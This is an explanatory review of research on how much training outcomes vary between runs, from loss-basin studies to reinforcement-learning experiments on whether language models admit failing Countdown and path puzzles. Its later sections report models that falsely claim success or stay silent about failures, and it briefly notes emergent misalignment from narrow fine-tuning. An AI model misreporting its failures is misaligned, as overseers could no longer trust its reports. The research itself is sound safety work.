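Two models can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network that computes max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) returns the absolute value of x both when a = 1 and b = −1 and when a = −1 and b = 1, because the two neurons have only swapped places. Averaging the two models gives a model with a = b = 0, which returns 0 for every input. The third measure therefore reorders the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible before recomputing the barrier. The fourth compares the copies' internal activations on the same images, using an angle that is 0 when the activations are perfectly similar and π/2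 when they are dissimilar.

At the start of training, disturbing the initial weights by 0.01 per cent of their size produced a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. That change is smaller than the rounding differences that hardware normally introduces, so two runs with the same seed on different machines could end in different basins.

The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after only 0.5 per cent of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10 per cent of the initial weights produced any barrier.

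Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Copies with larger barriers between them also had less similar activations. Combining the outputs of two copies improved accuracy more when their activations were less similar, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the disturbances produce real differences in function. They cannot rule out that a better matching algorithm would remove the barriers, but they think this is unlikely.

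As evidence for a claim about retraining, the result concerns basins rather than particular behaviours. All the networks reached 88 to 90 per cent accuracy, and the researchers did not test them for particular habits. Copies with no barrier between them still had somewhat different activations, and such models can disagree on individual images. So a developer who knows the basin may still not know how the model will treat a given input.

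Changes to the training recipe can make the start of training less sensitive. A wider, shallower network helped, as did raising the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) more gradually at the beginning. Even together, these changes did not eliminate the barriers. The paper's account of other settings is hard to use because its main text says that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while its appendix says the opposite about both.

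### Disturbances during fine-tuning

One might expect fine-tuning to be less sensitive because it starts from weights that already contain a great deal of structure, and this was true of the image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from a late pretraining checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1 per cent produced no measurable barrier, even at the beginning of fine-tuning. The copies' weights still ended about 40 units apart, and the distance was nearly the same for a disturbance of 0.001 per cent as for one of 1 per cent. Judging by the distance between weights would therefore have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning was sensitive to these disturbances.

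More pretraining did not always help language models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on two of the five tasks the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a billion-parameter language model, when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The researchers speculate that the models had fitted the pretraining text too closely and become brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the exact ordering of checkpoints may not be reliable. Still, a company should not assume that a more heavily pretrained base model will make its fine-tuning more repeatable.

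### High and low path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe two extreme pictures of training. They are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth.

Under *high path dependence*, the final model depends strongly on which circuits it learns early. A circuit is a group of connected parts in a network that together perform some function. The early circuits vary between runs, and once one of them handles part of the task, training puts little pressure on the network to learn another way of doing it. Predicting the final model requires working out the order in which the network learns things.

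Under *low path dependence*, training runs reach the same result regardless of how they start. Better circuits form later in training and replace the clumsy early ones. One can predict the result from a fixed bias in the training process, such as a bias toward functions that need few components, without following each step of training.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
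| Another finished run of the recipe | Weak evidence about the next run | Good evidence about the next run |
| A checkpoint halfway through this run | Good evidence about this run's final model | Weak evidence, since late changes can overturn it |
| A small change to the recipe | May change the behaviour | Probably leaves the behaviour alone |

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers honestly, but has a test for honesty that works only on fairly weak models. If training is highly path-dependent, the developer can run the test midway and expect the honesty to last as the model becomes more capable. If path dependence is low, a new circuit may arise near the end of training and remove whatever made the model honest, even if it had seemed stable until then. But the developer could then also use the finished model from the last run as evidence, because the next one should resemble it.

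Hebbar and Hubinger point out that these are two questions, one about consistency over time and one about consistency between runs. Treating path dependence as a single scale assumes that a recipe with more of one kind of consistency has less of the other, which they leave open. This assumption need not hold, because a behaviour could appear early in every run and stay, in which case checkpoints and other runs would both predict it. A behaviour could also vary between runs and be settled only late, in which case neither would predict it. Feng and colleagues repeatedly continued training from halfway through reinforcement learning and still got different rates of admitting failure, which shows that some of the variation can arise that late.

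### Regions that trap a run

The 100 fine-tuned BERT models that McCoy and colleagues tested provide good evidence for high path dependence. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took the five models that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least. They found little loss barrier between two good models or between two bad ones, but generally found one between a good model and a bad one. The barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the researchers could see it without the special test sentences.

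They then grouped all the models by their *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. But models in the smaller cluster did better against a different shortcut, that of assuming a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, such as inferring "it rained" from "if it rained, the match stopped".

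Juneja and colleagues followed BERT models learning to recognise duplicate questions, to see whether the models that relied on shortcuts just needed more training. Some shortcut models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the other cluster, while those nearer the centre moved further in. Inspecting a model midway through training could therefore support a confident prediction if it was near the centre, but not if it was near the edge. The researchers suggest that developers may be able to predict a model's final shortcut early in training, but leave a practical method to future work.

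Fine-tuned text classifiers may be unusual in this respect. Juneja and colleagues contrast their results with work on image classification, where runs generally reach the same basin once researchers have matched the neurons. Their evidence also comes from only three tasks, and on one, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying models were extremely rare.

### A circuit that forms in every run

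Language models provide a good contrasting example. An *attention head* is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Ada Novak" appears in a text, an induction head makes "Novak" more likely after the next "Ada".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 language models during training. At every size, models with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly early in training, just as they became much better at using preceding text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time or not at all, the improvement changed to match.

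In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Neel Nanda, one of Olsson's co-authors, counts this as evidence against path dependence. He adds that, in his experience, the timing is very sensitive to how the model represents token positions. So a developer could be confident that induction heads will form but less sure when, and would need to allow for that when choosing a checkpoint to inspect.

The result does not extend easily to the behaviours that developers worry about. Noticing repetition helps to predict almost any text, so the training objective strongly rewards induction heads. The MNLI objective hardly constrains how a classifier handles sentence pairs in which the subject and object are swapped, so we should expect that behaviour to vary more between runs.

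Circuits that form early can also lose their role later in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines small transformers on an artificial task. Early in training, attention heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answer. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, because induction heads in the second layer were producing the answer. Someone who had inspected the network early would have been wrong about which parts would produce its answers at the end of training.

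### Sensitivity as a property of the recipe

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared the routes that 40 runs of the same recipe took through training. They sorted the checkpoints into a few states using 14 statistics and a hidden Markov model. Van der Wal and colleagues later sorted checkpoints from the PolyPythias runs into a few states too.

Training runs of a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 diverged into different sequences of states soon after the start. The time a run spent in each state accounted for about 98 per cent of the variance in how long it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy. All 40 runs of a standard ResNet-18 learning to classify CIFAR-100 images passed through the same states in the same order.

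The researchers then reversed the pattern. When they removed two stabilising features from the ResNet, batch normalisation and residual connections, its runs split near the start. One branch took about 3,500 steps on average to reach the accuracy threshold, and the other about 7,300. When they added layer normalisation to the transformer and made its batches smaller, all its runs took the same route and learned about 30 times faster. How much the seed mattered therefore depended on the training recipe, not just the task. This supports Robert Kirk's recommendation, in a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, to ask about the path dependence of a particular training process instead of machine learning as a whole. Hubinger agreed and called it an important place to intervene.

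Hu and colleagues calculated the 98 per cent figure from completed runs, so it is not a forecast. It also concerns how quickly a model learns, not what it does afterwards. Two models can follow the same route and still end up different, because fourteen summary statistics can develop similarly in networks that end in different basins. Kwok and colleagues showed that changing one weight can make image classifiers end in different basins.

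### How long the initial weights matter

The most direct way to test whether training removes the influence of its starting point is to vary the size of the initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 25 different scales of random initial weights and ten seeds at each scale. They define *initialisation memory* as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across scales.

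With basic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, ResNet-9 learned to classify more than 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly at every scale. But its average test accuracy was 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale and 58.6 per cent at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. A developer could not have detected this gap from training accuracy alone. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left it almost unchanged.

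Other training recipes nearly removed the effect. With Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of gradient descent, the gap was 0.0 points and test accuracy was 94.2 per cent.

A simple calculation shows why more training need not help. Suppose the data have no effect on a certain weight w, as with the edge pixels in the earlier example of a simple classifier. Basic gradient descent never changes it. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that w becomes (1 − ηλ)w, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After many steps, the weight is approximately

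w₀ exp(−λ Ση),

where w₀ is its initial value and Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. With 100,000 steps, an average η of 0.005 and λ = 0.01, the exponent is −5 and less than 1 per cent of the initial value remains. If λ is zero, all of it remains however long training lasts.

Das and colleagues use λ Ση as one measure of how far training has erased the initial scale. They measure the forgetting caused by random noise in gradient descent as the sum of η² divided by the batch size. By that second measure, a learning rate η ten times lower makes forgetting a hundred times slower, and larger batches slow it further. Their results agree with both effects in direction. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the gap from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but only from 26.5 to 23.8 with batches of 128.

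These experiments vary the scale of the initial weights, a recipe setting that the developer chooses, and average over seeds at each scale. A memory of zero therefore means that the scale does not affect average accuracy, but the particular random weights may still affect the final model. Kwok and colleagues' standard recipe uses the same learning rate and batch size as the well-tuned recipe here, and in their experiments changing one weight was enough to change the basin. Both results can be true, because models in different basins can have the same accuracy.

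### Three probabilities for one behaviour

A finished model counts as good here if its failure rate is at most ε. A developer may want the probability of a good model given the recipe, given the recipe and the initial weights, or given the recipe and a checkpoint from midway through training. These are three different retraining claims, because each holds a larger set of facts F fixed than the one before. The probability given the recipe is the average of the probabilities given each possible checkpoint, weighted by how often runs of the recipe produce that checkpoint.

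Suppose that after a tenth of training, 70 per cent of runs are in a basin from which 98 per cent end up good, and the other 30 per cent are in one from which only 5 per cent do. Given only the recipe, the probability that a run ends up good is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.70. If the initial weights carry no information about the basin, knowing them leaves the probability at 0.70. Given a checkpoint from that point in training, the probability is either 0.98 or 0.05, depending on the basin.

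Suppose a team saves one checkpoint in the better basin and finishes training from it 20 times. There is a 0.94 probability that at most one of the 20 models will be bad. The team can reasonably claim that another continuation from this checkpoint will probably be good. If it predicts the same for runs from scratch, it will be wrong about three times in ten.

Fixing the initial weights may change the probability very little. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models varied widely on swapped sentences even though all started from the same pretrained weights, and most of the variance in the gender associations that D'Amour and colleagues measured also arose during fine-tuning.

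We can estimate how much of the variation in a model's rate of some behaviour is settled by a checkpoint by comparing pairs of models. If two models come from independent runs of the recipe, the average squared difference in their rates is twice the total variance. If they are continued from the same checkpoint, it is twice the variance that remains once the checkpoint is fixed. Dividing the second average by the first, with many checkpoints and runs, gives the share of the variance that arises after the checkpoint. If the share is 0.1, the outcome is mostly settled by then.

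*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares branches resumed from a saved checkpoint with an independent run. The branches keep the state of the training algorithm but train on the remaining data in a different order. The independent run has different initial weights and a different data order from the start. All the models have been trained on the same data by each point of comparison, so differences in content cannot explain the result. Studying a single learned habit this way would require many such pairs, because two runs can agree by luck.

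Cost often limits which claims researchers can test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that is meant to shape a model's values. Most of its results use a single model, because retraining costs much more than further testing. To check how much results vary, the researchers repeated the final fine-tuning from the same midtrained model. These repeats can only support a claim about models fine-tuned from that midtrained model.

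If outcomes are settled early, a developer can also use the checkpoint to improve the odds of a good model. In the example above, a test that perfectly identified the basin after a tenth of training would let the developer abandon bad runs and start again. This would take about 1.43 starts on average, adding only about 4 per cent to the training needed for one full run, and would raise the probability that the finished model is good from 0.70 to 0.98. Finding such a test is difficult because a model may not yet show the behaviour at all after a tenth of its training. The higher probability also applies only if the developer repeats the test and the restarts at every retraining.

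## Admission of failure across repeated reinforcement learning runs

In the earlier experiments, the behaviours that varied most between runs were shortcuts that classifiers had picked up. Feng and colleagues studied whether a model admits that it failed to solve a problem, which they call *failure disclosure*. This behaviour matters more directly to the people who oversee the model. When they repeated the same reinforcement learning many times, the resulting models solved similar shares of the problems, but some admitted most of their failures and others admitted few.

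### A reward that ignores honesty

The main task is a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With the numbers 3, 5, 18 and 19 and the target 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)). A program can check any answer exactly, without human judgment.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate report of the failure. Every run started from the resulting model, which admitted failure in 68 per cent of its wrong answers on their test. The researchers then examined how this habit changed during training that did not reward it.

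The reward in that training depended only on whether an answer solved the puzzle. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works by comparison. At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of four puzzles. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to a puzzle from the reward of each one, and the difference is that answer's *advantage*. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. (The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Feng and colleagues used a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not.)

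Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. A wrong answer gets −0.25 whether it ends with an honest admission or claims success, so the reward does not favour honest failures over dishonest ones. It slightly discourages admissions, because they appear almost only in wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

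To measure the admission rate, the researchers gave each trained model the same 20 puzzles and sampled 24 answers to each puzzle, or 480 per model. A program searched the wrong answers for phrases the researchers had fixed before training, such as "unable to find", "closest" and "give up". A human reader who labelled 97 answers agreed with the program on 80 of them, and the program never flagged an admission where the reader saw none. The program can miss admissions that are worded differently, so the researchers also tried broader definitions.

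### Twenty runs of one recipe

After 300 training steps, the admission rates of 20 models trained with different seeds ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, while their solve rates on the same 480 answers ranged only from 0.340 to 0.490. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 5.5).

Sampling noise explains very little of this spread. Each model gave about 280 wrong answers, so if all the models had the same true rate, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03, but it was 0.185. By contrast, the solve rate on the full set of 100 puzzles from which the 20 came varied no more than chance would predict, much as in Jordan's image classifiers.

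The admission rate still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 on the 80 puzzles outside the 20 that the researchers had picked because the starting model failed on them and admitted it, so the choice of puzzles does not fully explain the spread. Differences in how the models worded their admissions explain more of it. Under the broadest definition of an admission, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113, which is about 2.4 times the standard deviation for solving. Some low-scoring models were evidently admitting failure in words that the original program did not recognise.

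Ten of the 20 models admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often. Their admission rates were almost uncorrelated with their solve rates (about −0.03), so a developer could not have found the more honest models by looking for the more capable ones.

Feng and colleagues call this pattern *selective reproducibility* because the same training recipe reproduces some behaviours much more closely than others. It also appears in ordinary fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used three seeds to train a model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. The fact that one behaviour repeats across runs is therefore weak evidence that another behaviour of the same models will.

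Variation between seeds can also make comparisons between training recipes unreliable. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. One reward gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each run showed a statistically significant effect, but under the first reward the sign differed between seeds. A researcher with one run per reward could have concluded that either reward was better, depending on the seeds.

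### Other models and tasks

| Setting | Runs | Solve rate | Admission rate | Standard deviation: solving / admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.340 to 0.490 | 0.257 to 0.903 | 0.047 / 0.185 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.375 to 0.492 | 0.072 to 0.903 | 0.034 / 0.255 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.460 to 0.610 | 0.000 to 0.986 | 0.044 / 0.349 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.150 to 0.561 | 0.000 to 0.770 | 0.122 / 0.281 |
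| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.302 to 0.619 | 0.056 to 0.628 | 0.106 / 0.238 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 0.227 to 0.263 | 0.673 to 0.814 | 0.013 / 0.047 |

The contrast was even larger for OLMo, a model from a different developer, than for Qwen. It was also larger on a second task, finding the shortest route through a small grid with blocked cells, where a valid but longer route counts as a failure. Admission was also unstable in the larger Qwen models, but their solve rate varied a good deal as well, so these runs are weaker evidence that the instability is specific to admission.

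With the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers only asked for failure reports in the prompt, and the rate still varied widely. This addresses the objection that in the smaller experiments they had installed the habit artificially through fine-tuning. The program missed many of this model's admissions. Based on a blind reading of the answers, the rate ranged from an estimated 0.173 to 1.000.

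PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave a similar ratio between the two standard deviations, about 3.6, but the admission rate itself varied much less. The size of the spread matters more than the ratio for predicting how honest the next model will be, and by that measure the PPO recipe was far more predictable. This may be because the models learned less. Their solve rates were low, and their admission rates stayed fairly near the initial 68 per cent.

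Feng and colleagues say that large variation is not inevitable, and cite smaller experiments with other model families. Three runs of Gemma-2-2B did not show the broad pattern, and three runs of Phi-4 all admitted failure at a high rate even though their solve rates differed. This is weak evidence of stability, because if admission rates follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of the original Qwen runs, three runs will fall within 0.2 of one another about 27 per cent of the time. Three runs of a larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a standard deviation of 0.221 at the same point in training, although the researchers used a broader definition of admission there. It is too early to tell developers that choosing Gemma avoids the problem.

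### Rounding errors and late randomness

The 20 original runs differed in everything that the seed controls. To find out how small a difference could matter, the researchers kept the seed fixed and changed only how the processor divided its work. Each training step uses 32 answers. The processor can handle them in batches of anywhere from one to all 32, and then adds up their effects on the weights. The total would be the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding differs with the batch size. In one check from identical weights, two ways of dividing the answers gave updates that differed by about 2 per cent.

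| Answers processed together | Admission rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

The standard deviation of these six admission rates is about 0.25. Six runs cannot show that rounding matters more than the seed, but they suggest that it can matter about as much. All five exact repeats of one configuration matched, so an unnoticed source of randomness is unlikely to explain the variation. Changing the processor type had a similar effect, with admission rates of 0.787 on one type and 0.204 on the other, at similar solve rates.

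Recording the seed lets a developer reproduce the model only if the hardware and the division of work also stay the same. A company that expects to rent different processors next year should count rounding among the things that vary between runs.

Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers became much less sensitive to small disturbances soon after training began. Admission of failure stayed sensitive for longer. Feng and colleagues restored complete saved states from step 150 or step 240 and continued each to step 300 ten times, changing only the randomness in the answers sampled afterwards. In the test with the widest spread, out of eight, the ten admission rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880.

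That test is not typical. The median standard deviation over the eight tests was 0.10, and four of them measured how often the model used a neutral sentence in place of an admission. The checkpoint from which training continued made a large difference. In the test with the widest spread, continuing the run from step 240 gave results from 0.177 to 0.530, while continuing another run from step 150 gave results from 0.556 to 0.911. Two checkpoints from the same point in the same recipe can therefore leave the outcome open to very different degrees.

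Admission rates halfway through training were also a poor guide to how the original 20 runs would rank at the end. The correlation between their rankings at step 150 and step 300 was only 0.14, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.56. The spread in admission rates across runs grew from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300.

Feng and colleagues also looked for where in an answer the models begin to differ. They cut failed answers off just after the last attempt at a solution and let the models continue. In the fine-tuning examples, a failure report began with a new paragraph. Inserting only that paragraph break raised the admission rate and cut the standard deviation from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make the models any more consistent, but supplying the first two words of a report raised the rate by a further 14 percentage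 points. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from whether a model starts a report at all. The experiment cannot show whether a model that does not report a failure had detected it.

### Why loosely taught habits drift

The researchers next tested whether admitting failure was a special case. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which an arbitrary half of the correct solutions and an arbitrary half of the failures opened with "Thanks for the question." The fine-tuned model used the phrase in 49 per cent of its answers. After 20 separate runs of reinforcement learning that neither rewarded nor penalised the phrase, the resulting models used it at rates from 0 to 90 per cent.

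They then made the phrase depend on a marker in the prompt. Each prompt ended with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples used the phrase after A and never after B. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it more than 99 per cent of the time.

The reward ignored the phrase in both experiments, so a lack of reward cannot by itself explain the drift. A simple model suggests what might. Suppose each answer contains the phrase with probability p, regardless of whether the answer is correct. For the eight answers to one puzzle, let Aᵢ be the advantage of answer i, and let xᵢ be 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 otherwise. The push that training gives to the phrase is then roughly

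Σ Aᵢxᵢ.

The advantages sum to zero, so the push is zero on average. In any particular group, though, the phrase may happen to appear more often in the correct answers or in the wrong ones. The variance of the push is

p(1 − p) Σ Aᵢ².

When half of the answers contain the phrase (p = 0.5), the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and random changes can add up over hundreds of steps. When p = 0.999, the factor is about 0.001. Nearly every answer then contains the phrase, so there is almost nothing to compare. A habit will therefore drift if fine-tuning leaves it at an intermediate rate, but will hardly move if fine-tuning makes it nearly certain. Real models are more complicated because changing the weights for one purpose also affects other behaviour.

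If this is right, the rule may have helped mainly by making the model's behaviour nearly certain. The experiment does not separate this effect from any other effect of the rule. A phrase that opened every fine-tuning example might be just as stable without any marker. By the same reasoning, a starting model that admits 99 per cent of its failures might keep that habit better than one that admits 68 per cent.

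Other controls show that a sentence's meaning does not determine how stable its use is across runs. The researchers trained models to respond to failure with one of four fixed sentences. The rates for the two admissions of failure ranged from 0.41 to 0.91 and from 0.19 to 0.91. The other two sentences were unrelated to failure. The rate for a line about a copper kettle ranged from 0.59 to 0.94, and the rate for "Roses are red, violets are blue." ranged from 0.10 to 0.91. The results support the general claim that habits can vary greatly between runs when training constrains them only weakly. They do not show how much a given habit will vary, and Feng and colleagues leave that prediction to future work.

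They tested a more specific explanation, that admissions face a slight pressure against them because they appear in wrong answers. This pressure was present in all 517 groups they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from it raised the admission rate by 0.19, but larger experiments found no clear effect. Removing the pressure altogether in 20 pairs did not detectably reduce the spread, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points.

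### Penalising drift on failed answers

The main remedy that Feng and colleagues tested discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, but only on answers that fail.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.
2. After the model has written its answers at a training step, select those that are wrong but in a valid format.
3. For each token in those answers, compute r = log(p_ref/p), where p is the probability that the current model gives the token and p_ref is the probability that the reference gives it.
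4. Add β(eʳ − r − 1) to the training loss for each of these tokens, divided by the same constant at every step. The researchers set β to 0.04.

The expression eʳ − r − 1 is zero when the two models give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, then r is 0.69 and the expression is 0.31. Averaged over the tokens the current model might write next, the expression equals the KL divergence of the current model from the reference. The penalty has no term specific to admissions and applies to the whole of each failed answer, including the arithmetic.

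A similar penalty on all answers used to be routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the standard implementation of GRPO includes the KL distance in its loss. Feng and colleagues left it out of their main runs, as several recent recipes for training reasoning models do. The large spread in those runs is therefore evidence about recipes without this penalty, and a developer who still uses it should see less variation.

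In 20 pairs of runs with Qwen 1.5B, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. (The 0.189 comes from the same models as the earlier 0.185, with newly sampled answers.) The average admission rate changed little, from 0.63 to 0.68, and the solve rate fell by 6 percentage points. Applying the penalty to every answer reduced the standard deviation to 0.069 but lowered the solve rate by about 8 points. On the shortest-path task, the penalty on failed answers reduced the standard deviation by about 70 per cent and also lowered the solve rate by about 8 points.

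The smaller spread could simply reflect slower learning, because admission rates spread out during training and the penalised runs had made less progress by step 300. To check this, Feng and colleagues compared the penalised runs at the end of training with the unpenalised runs at step 150, when their average solve rate was about the same. The standard deviation in the unpenalised runs was 0.139 at step 150 and 0.189 at the end, compared with 0.089 in the penalised runs. Slower learning could therefore account for about half of the reduction from 0.189 to 0.089, and the penalty seems to have some further effect. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and they say that it does not fully separate the two effects.

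Slower progress is a less likely explanation for the narrower spread in the 7B model. Over 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090 while the solve rate rose by about 7 points. After analysing the first 11 pairs, the researchers specified the other eight before running them, and those eight showed the same narrowing.

The penalty seems to act mostly on the failed reasoning that comes before any report. Applying it only to that reasoning roughly halved the spread, while applying it only to the end of the answer had no detectable effect. But the end contains few tokens, so the penalty there may have been too weak.

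The timing of the penalty may also matter. Starting from ten states reached with the penalty, the researchers continued training both with and without it. Keeping it reduced the standard deviation from 0.138 to 0.065. When they introduced the penalty halfway through runs that had trained without it, the spread fell on average, but this could have been due to chance.

### A consistent model may be a bad one

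*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as the similarity of the policies from separate runs of an algorithm. The paper warns that good performance should always be required as well, because an algorithm that returned the same fixed policy every time would be perfectly consistent even if that policy performed badly.

Feng and colleagues trained three of the unpenalised 1.5B models for another 300 steps, which made them much more predictable but also much less honest. The standard deviation of their admission rates fell from 0.273 to 0.023, but only because the rates had fallen to 0.039, 0.000 and 0.000. Under the broadest definition of admission, the rates were between 0.10 and 0.22.

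The reference penalty also preserves whatever the starting model does. Whether the penalty helps depends on the standard the developer sets. The estimates here assume that admission rates follow normal distributions with the means and standard deviations measured at 1.5B. If a model is acceptable when it admits at least half of its failures, about 25 per cent of runs without the penalty are unacceptable, compared with about 2 per cent of runs with it. But if the developer needs a rate of at least 0.8, about 18 per cent of runs without the penalty qualify, compared with about 10 per cent of runs with it. A developer who needs the higher rate and can do several runs would do better to leave out the penalty and keep the best model.

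At 7B the penalty improved both consistency and honesty, raising the average admission rate from 0.32 to 0.80. Under a classifier suited to the 7B models' answers, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and silent failures fell from 21 to 2 per cent. The benefit was so large partly because ordinary training had made the models admit failure less often than the starting model did.

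A developer can also reward admissions directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* traces many unwanted behaviours to reward signals that must combine correctness, helpfulness, safety and people's preferences. Feng and colleagues cite work that instead trains models to confess in a separate channel. They consider direct reward suitable when developers can define and score the desired behaviour, but note that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model still does occasionally. In their programming experiments, reward alone did not bring back accurate failure reports once the model had stopped producing them.

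### Predicting the next run

Suppose someone trains a 21st model with the original recipe and a new seed. If the 21 runs are exchangeable, each has a 1/21 chance of having the highest admission rate and a 1/21 chance of having the lowest. The new run therefore has a 19/21 chance, or about 90 per cent, of falling within the range of the first 20, which is 0.257 to 0.903.

The calculation does not assume any particular distribution. It relies on a theorem, reviewed by Kuchibhotla (2020) in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, that exchangeable quantities are equally likely to fall in any order, with ties broken at random. Kuchibhotla also proves that results are exchangeable when each depends on its own independent seed and on a factor common to all the runs. An undiscovered fault in the fine-tuning examples would therefore not invalidate the prediction, provided the next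 run used the same examples.

The figure of 19/21 is an average over all the sets of 20 runs that the researchers might have obtained, so this particular range may contain more or less than 19/21 of future runs. If the seeds are independent, one can be 95 per cent confident that it contains at least 78 per cent of them. The range is less likely to contain several future runs at once. The next 12 runs will all fall within it only if the highest and lowest of the 32 runs are both among the first 20, which has a probability of (20 × 19)/(32 × 31), or about 38 per cent.

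A developer who worries only about dishonesty can use just the lower end of the range. The next model has a 20/21 chance of admitting at least 25.7 per cent of its failures. If we count each unadmitted failure as an error, this is a retraining claim with ε = 0.743 and δ of about 0.048. The evidence for this claim is good, but few people would want to deploy a model with such a high error bound.

The prediction no longer applies if the developer changes something that could affect the admission rate, such as the starting model, the puzzles, the algorithm, the length of training or the penalty. Even changes that look purely technical can matter. The run that processed one answer at a time had an admission rate of 0.186, and the run on the other type of processor had 0.204, both lower than any of the first 20 runs. One of the continuations from a saved state had a rate of 0.112. The comparison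 is also invalid if the developer changes the test puzzles or the definition of an admission, or trains several new models and reports only the best.

A developer who expects the processor to vary can still make such a prediction by choosing the processor at random for each of the 20 runs and for the next one. The range would probably be wider, but it would cover the kind of retraining the developer plans to do.

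### How far the results extend

Feng and colleagues chose tasks in which a program can check whether an answer is wrong, and they acknowledge that their results therefore do not show how common the effect is in deployed systems. Their test prompts are fixed sets that do not represent what users ask. The encouraging result for the penalty at 7B comes from one model on one task, and the paragraph-break experiment depends on the format that the researchers taught the model.

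They also use step 300 as a common point of comparison and do not claim that behaviour has settled by then. The few runs they continued past that point had mixed results. The three small Qwen models all nearly stopped admitting failure, while five 7B models still ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 at step 600. The standard deviation across three runs of a 7B version of OLMo rose from 0.099 at step 300 to 0.442 at step 1,200. A developer who plans to train for longer would have to repeat the measurement at the new length.

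## Misalignment that appears in some runs and not in others

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

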